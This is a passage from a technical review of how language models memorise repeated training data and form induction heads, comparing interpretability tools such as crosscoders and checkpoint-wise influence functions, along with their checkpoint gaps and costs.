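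The other comparisons between language models are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 repeats than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. But the larger model trained with batches of 40 sequences and the smaller one with batches of 128, which gave each passage more weight in the larger model's updates. The larger model's learning rate was also about a quarter of the smaller one's, which has the opposite effect. Von Arx and Dieudonné found more memorisation at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but they had to use a looser measure of overlap because the smaller models produced too few exact continuations.

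Researchers agree less about why larger models memorise after fewer presentations. Huang and colleagues emphasise that better language models can reconstruct more of a passage and so have less to store. This cannot be the full explanation, because larger models also memorised random strings after fewer presentations, and no model can reconstruct those without having stored them. Nguyen and colleagues propose that larger models have more attention heads or wider ones, which can pass a more detailed cue to the MLPs. In their data, models of all sizes within a design improved with practice at about the same rate, but larger ones kept improving for longer. Both explanations could apply to language models.

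Larger models often also train on more text, which dilutes each passage. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* runs. A passage with 256 copies in that corpus would appear about once every 59 billion tokens. *Hubble* shows that model size and dilution have opposite effects on memorisation, but with only two model sizes and two corpus sizes, it can't show which effect would be stronger at Llama 3's scale.

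## How well interpretability tools follow these changes during training

Planting passages in the training data shows how many copies a model needs to memorise them, but not what changes inside the model as it does so. Studying those changes requires tools that work on partly trained models. The table compares the tools from the earlier experiments with two others: crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several checkpoints, and influence at successive checkpoints, which estimates how training on one token would affect another at each stage.

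| Tool | What it measures | Must the circuit be known? | What it needs | Cause or coincidence? | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | Where a head attends | Yes | Random tokens, one checkpoint | Coincidence | 13 billion (Olsson and colleagues) |
| Logit attribution | How much each head raises a token's score | No | A prompt, one checkpoint | Direct contribution only | 1 billion (Şahin and colleagues) |
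| Extraction | Whether a passage comes out word for word | No | Training passages, one checkpoint | Neither, without a control model | 12 billion (Prashanth and colleagues) |
| Ablation | What fails without a component | No, but someone must choose what to remove | Test and control text, one checkpoint | Cause | 6.9 billion (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) |
| Swapping states or layers | What one model can supply to another | No | Two matching models or checkpoints | Cause | 410 million (Baherwani and colleagues) |
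| Loss decomposition | How parts of an update change the loss on a passage | No | Training text, many checkpoints, optimiser data | Cause, for a simulated update | 6.9 billion (Eichin and colleagues) |
| Mechanistic data attribution | Which documents strengthen a head | Yes | Training text, frequent checkpoints | Estimate, until retraining confirms it | 7 billion scored, 160 million retrained |
| Retraining with a changed loss | What develops without a given reward | No | A full run for each condition | Cause | 2.8 billion (Şahin and colleagues) |
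| Crosscoders | Which features appear or fade | No | Training text, two or more checkpoints | Coincidence, unless researchers remove features | 6.9 billion |
| Influence at successive checkpoints | Whether losses on two tokens move together | No | Test text, many checkpoints | Estimate, until retraining confirms it | 14 million |

Prefix matching takes little enough compute to use on large models, but it works only for a circuit that someone has already described. Logit attribution works without such a description, but it did not reveal how repeated data had disrupted the induction heads that Hernandez and colleagues studied.

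### Gaps between checkpoints

Induction heads can form after 64 million to 3 billion tokens, in earlier results cited by Aoyama and colleagues. Many OLMo models have no checkpoint before about 4 billion tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used a version of OLMo with a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens, but that is still later than the roughly 1 billion at which the law for induction heads predicts they will form.

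Few of Pythia's 154 checkpoints fall in the period when induction heads form. They were saved at updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth update, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. When Chen and colleagues retrained the 14-million-parameter model, its induction score rose steeply between updates 1,200 and 2,000. The public checkpoints at updates 1,000 and 2,000 have none between them, so they would show almost nothing of how the score rose.

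When measurements are 1,000 updates apart, a sudden change looks the same as a gradual one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a head in a 160-million-parameter model that gave 0.009 of its attention to the second mention of an item at update 2,000 and 0.849 at update 3,000. The change could have taken 50 updates or the whole thousand.

The study chose this head for its behaviour in the finished model and then traced it back through training. This method could miss another head that did the same job earlier and then stopped. That is plausible, because *Position* cites evidence that a mechanism can stay the same while the components involved in it change.

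Unequal gaps between checkpoints also distort comparisons between models. Some models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* have checkpoints 2 billion tokens apart, and others have checkpoints 20 billion apart. If heads formed at 3 billion tokens in a model from each group, they could first show up at 4 billion in one and at 20 billion in the other.

Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints of their own models at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. This schedule needs only 30 checkpoints, and the token count at most doubles from one to the next.

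Developers can track a known circuit during training without saving the weights. The prefix-matching score, for example, requires only a short string of random tokens, so they can record it every few updates. They still need saved weights to answer questions that come up only after training.

### Crosscoders

At each token, a model's internal state is a list of a few thousand numbers, and a concept may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. One feature might respond to prepositions and another to plural nouns. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate sets of features, which researchers couldn't compare directly.

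A crosscoder learns one set for all the checkpoints. It reads the state $x_c$ from every checkpoint $c$ on the same token, calculates one list of feature activations $f$, and uses it to reconstruct each state:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}f + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

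$$\sum_c \lVert x_c-\hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert,$$

where the first part penalises reconstruction errors and the second keeps the number of active features small.

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint, and the lengths of these vectors show whether the feature has appeared or faded. If a feature's vector has length 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 0.6 at a later one, its relative decoder norm is $0.6/(0.2+0.6) = 0.75$, so the feature is stronger at the later checkpoint.

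A long vector doesn't mean that the model relies on the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's grammar, for example its preference for "have" over "has" after "The octopi". They then calculated what share of the feature's total effect came from each checkpoint. These are some of their results for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model:

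| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on these grammar tests barely changed after 4 billion tokens, but its features kept changing, often shifting from specific word pieces to broader grammatical categories. When Bayazit and colleagues removed features one at a time, the results usually matched these shares better than they matched the vector lengths.

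The shares don't show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 for both, the same as a feature whose effect didn't change.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders, on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex features form later. They connect this to earlier evidence of two stages, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

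### What crosscoders fail to reconstruct

To measure reconstruction error, Bayazit and colleagues replaced the state in the model's middle layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction and recorded how much the loss rose. The error was larger when the checkpoints were far apart, especially at the later one:

| Model | Checkpoints, in billions of tokens | Rise in loss at the earlier one | Rise in loss at the later one |
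|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 4 and 286 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| OLMo | 4 and 33 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| OLMo | 33 and 3,048 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 55 and 341 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the most distant pair of OLMo checkpoints, 425 of the 16,384 features never became active, compared with none in the closer pairs. Bayazit and colleagues describe the models as largely recoverable and report a rise of about 0.35 for distant checkpoints. But the rise reached 0.54 for the last checkpoint in a crosscoder trained on three Pythia checkpoints.

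These errors are large compared with the effects of repeated data. The largest model that Chudnovsky and colleagues trained had a loss only about 0.08 nats higher at the worst repeat count than without repeats. A crosscoder could therefore reconstruct most of a model's state and still miss what repetition changed.

The penalty on active features can also make an existing feature look new. If a feature matters little at the early checkpoint, shrinking its vector to zero there lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error.

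Features that are easy to label may not result from training. *Position* cites work in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible features even for models with random weights.

These crosscoders also read only the output of one middle layer, so they might detect information that an induction head had added, but they couldn't show where the head attended.

### Influence between repeated tokens

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used a version of influence functions that works at any checkpoint, even before the loss has reached a minimum. From the checkpoint, they take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the starting weights, and record the losses on a set of test tokens along the way. The influence of token $i$ on token $j$ is

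$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the two losses. As an invented example, suppose the loss on one token is 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 at four steps, while the loss on another is 3.0, 3.3, 2.7 and 3.0. They rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.03, so more training on either token should lower the loss on both.

Lee and colleagues expected influence to peak when a model learns something abruptly. Suppose the weights could be in one of two states, with probability $\pi$ of a state that can copy. If copying lowers the losses on two tokens by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, their covariance includes the extra term

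$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

For two tokens that each improve by 5 nats, this is 2.25 when $\pi = 0.1$ and 6.25 when $\pi = 0.5$. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap is how it connects to real training algorithms.

The method was first tried on public checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Influence between tokens that completed a repeated word pair began to change at update 128, strengthened until about update 30,000 and then fell. The early change may not come from copying, because many repeated pairs in real text, such as "of the", are common in text generally. *Position* cites evidence that models learn such word-pair statistics early in training.

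The public checkpoints were also too far apart between updates 1,000 and 10,000, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 updates for the first 20,000. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so only copying could help the model predict the second half of every sequence.

The losses on repeated tokens from different sequences suddenly became much more correlated. The correlation peaked and then levelled off. Losses on tokens in the first halves did not become more correlated with each other or with losses in the second halves.

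The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before this correlation did. Influence therefore didn't detect the change any earlier than the prefix-matching score. But it can be calculated without identifying the attention heads involved, so it could detect a skill whose circuit is unknown. Researchers would still need test text that a model can predict only by using that skill, as they had here.

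### When extra copying practice helps

Lee and colleagues then tested whether timing matters by training a 3-million-parameter model several times. In each run, they gave tokens that completed a repeated pair four times their usual weight in the loss for only 500 updates. In the ordinary run, induction heads formed at about update 7,000.

Extra weight in the first 500 updates, or from update 1,000 to 1,500, delayed the induction heads or kept them from forming properly. It made little difference from update 2,000 to 2,500, and it made the heads form sooner in windows starting at updates 4,000 and 5,000. The runs started with the same parameters and used the same data order, so the extra weight must have caused these differences. But Lee and colleagues had no runs with extra weight on random tokens, so some of the early disruption could come from larger updates in general.

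This result might help explain why Sabry and Belz gained so little from copying exercises, which they concentrated at the start of training. Chen and colleagues added their synthetic documents shortly before or during the rise in induction scores, and the induction heads developed faster. The models differ too much in size to compare their update numbers directly, so this explanation is a guess.

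A training example's influence can even reverse during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. Training on "dog" first helped with "sparrow", because both are animals, but later made it harder for the network to separate birds from mammals. If a repeated document has similar effects in a language model, a single influence score might not show that the document helped at one stage of training and hurt at another.

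### Neither tool has been tried on controlled duplicates

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study using either tool on models trained with controlled numbers of duplicates. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, tokens repeated only within a context.

The closest work, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), describes a search for the sources of six famous passages that a model could complete. Training text that overlapped with the passages received high influence scores, but the experiment did not vary the number of copies.

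*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that self-influence, a passage's effect on the model's predictions of that same passage, can be a poor measure of memorisation when near-duplicates exist. If a licence occurs 100 times in the training data, removing one copy barely changes the model's loss on it, so each copy has little self-influence even though the model may have memorised the text. The paper recommends examining the influence of all training examples on a passage instead.

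The *Hubble* models would suit a crosscoder well. Twins at the same checkpoint have had equal amounts of training and differ mainly in the planted text, so the crosscoder wouldn't have to connect distant stages of training. For induction heads, researchers could measure influence between repeated random tokens in models trained with and without a heavily repeated pool. If memorised text displaces the heads, the correlation should rise later or less in the models trained with the repeated pool.

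### Misleading scores, thresholds and ablations

A score can rise even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what the score measures. Under HAPAX, some heads attended to the right token without raising its probability. *Position* gives the older example of neurons that respond to only one output class. Later work found that these neurons, which had seemed a promising way to interpret networks, harmed performance and were left over from early training.

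*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a stricter test. For induction, the test selects heads whose attention to the relevant position is at least 50 times the baseline. It then replaces their outputs with an average and compares the damage with that from doing the same to ten random groups of heads in the same layers. In the lowest two layers, results for the random groups vary so much that the comparison is of little use.

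An all-or-nothing measure can hide gradual learning. Aoyama and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a model's top prediction was the token that copying would give, so that token could move from last to second in their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens without changing accuracy. In the model they used to compare measures, accuracy improved slightly later than the prefix-matching score, logit attribution and the token's average rank. But all four changed abruptly at around the same time, so the sudden appearance of induction heads isn't simply a result of counting only correct top predictions.

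Averages can mislead in the opposite way. If nine tokens rank first and one ranks 10,001st, their average rank is 1,001, although the model copies almost perfectly. *Position* also cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that a smooth average loss can hide sudden progress on particular skills.

An ablation can stop a model from recalling a passage without showing where the text is stored. The first-layer head that Eichin and colleagues disabled, for example, may only help the model find its place in the passage.

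*Position* concludes from the work of Huang and colleagues that verbatim memorisation is tied to general language ability and that specific weights alone can't account for it. Huang and colleagues tested one layer at a time, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. Moving a component into a model that has forgotten the passage, as Nguyen and colleagues did with random strings, gives better evidence about whether the component stores the passage than removing it alone.

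### The case for studying training, and the cost

*Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should explain why a behaviour developed instead of only correcting it in the finished model. A good theory should help them predict a model's properties, adjust training while it is under way and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. For example, if a model starts to memorise private text, developers could change the data before the memory becomes fixed.

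If a finished *Hubble* model can't recite a passage, it may never have memorised it, or it may have memorised it and later forgotten it. Only checkpoints from earlier in training can show which happened. Researchers can also roughly predict when induction heads will form from the batch size and context size.

*Position* answers the objections that engineering already works well without theory, that neural networks are too complex for theory, that AI systems could automate the research, and that safety problems need immediate fixes. It accepts that short-term fixes are often necessary but argues that they don't prevent the same problems from coming back. It does not treat cost as a separate objection.

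But these comparisons take a lot of computing time. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to compare two checkpoints at one layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, and 12 hours to compare three. At 6 hours per pair, comparing all 153 neighbouring pairs of Pythia checkpoints would take about 920 hours for one layer and nearly 15,000 for all 16. The researchers expect comparisons of many checkpoints to be difficult above 7 billion parameters, though processing each checkpoint separately might help.

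Frequent checkpoints also need a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving it every 100 updates for the first 20,000 updates would require 2.8 terabytes, not counting the optimiser data that Eichin and colleagues lacked. Developers could avoid much of this by saving frequently only around the time they expect induction heads to form. The computation for retraining is harder to reduce, because every new condition needs another run.
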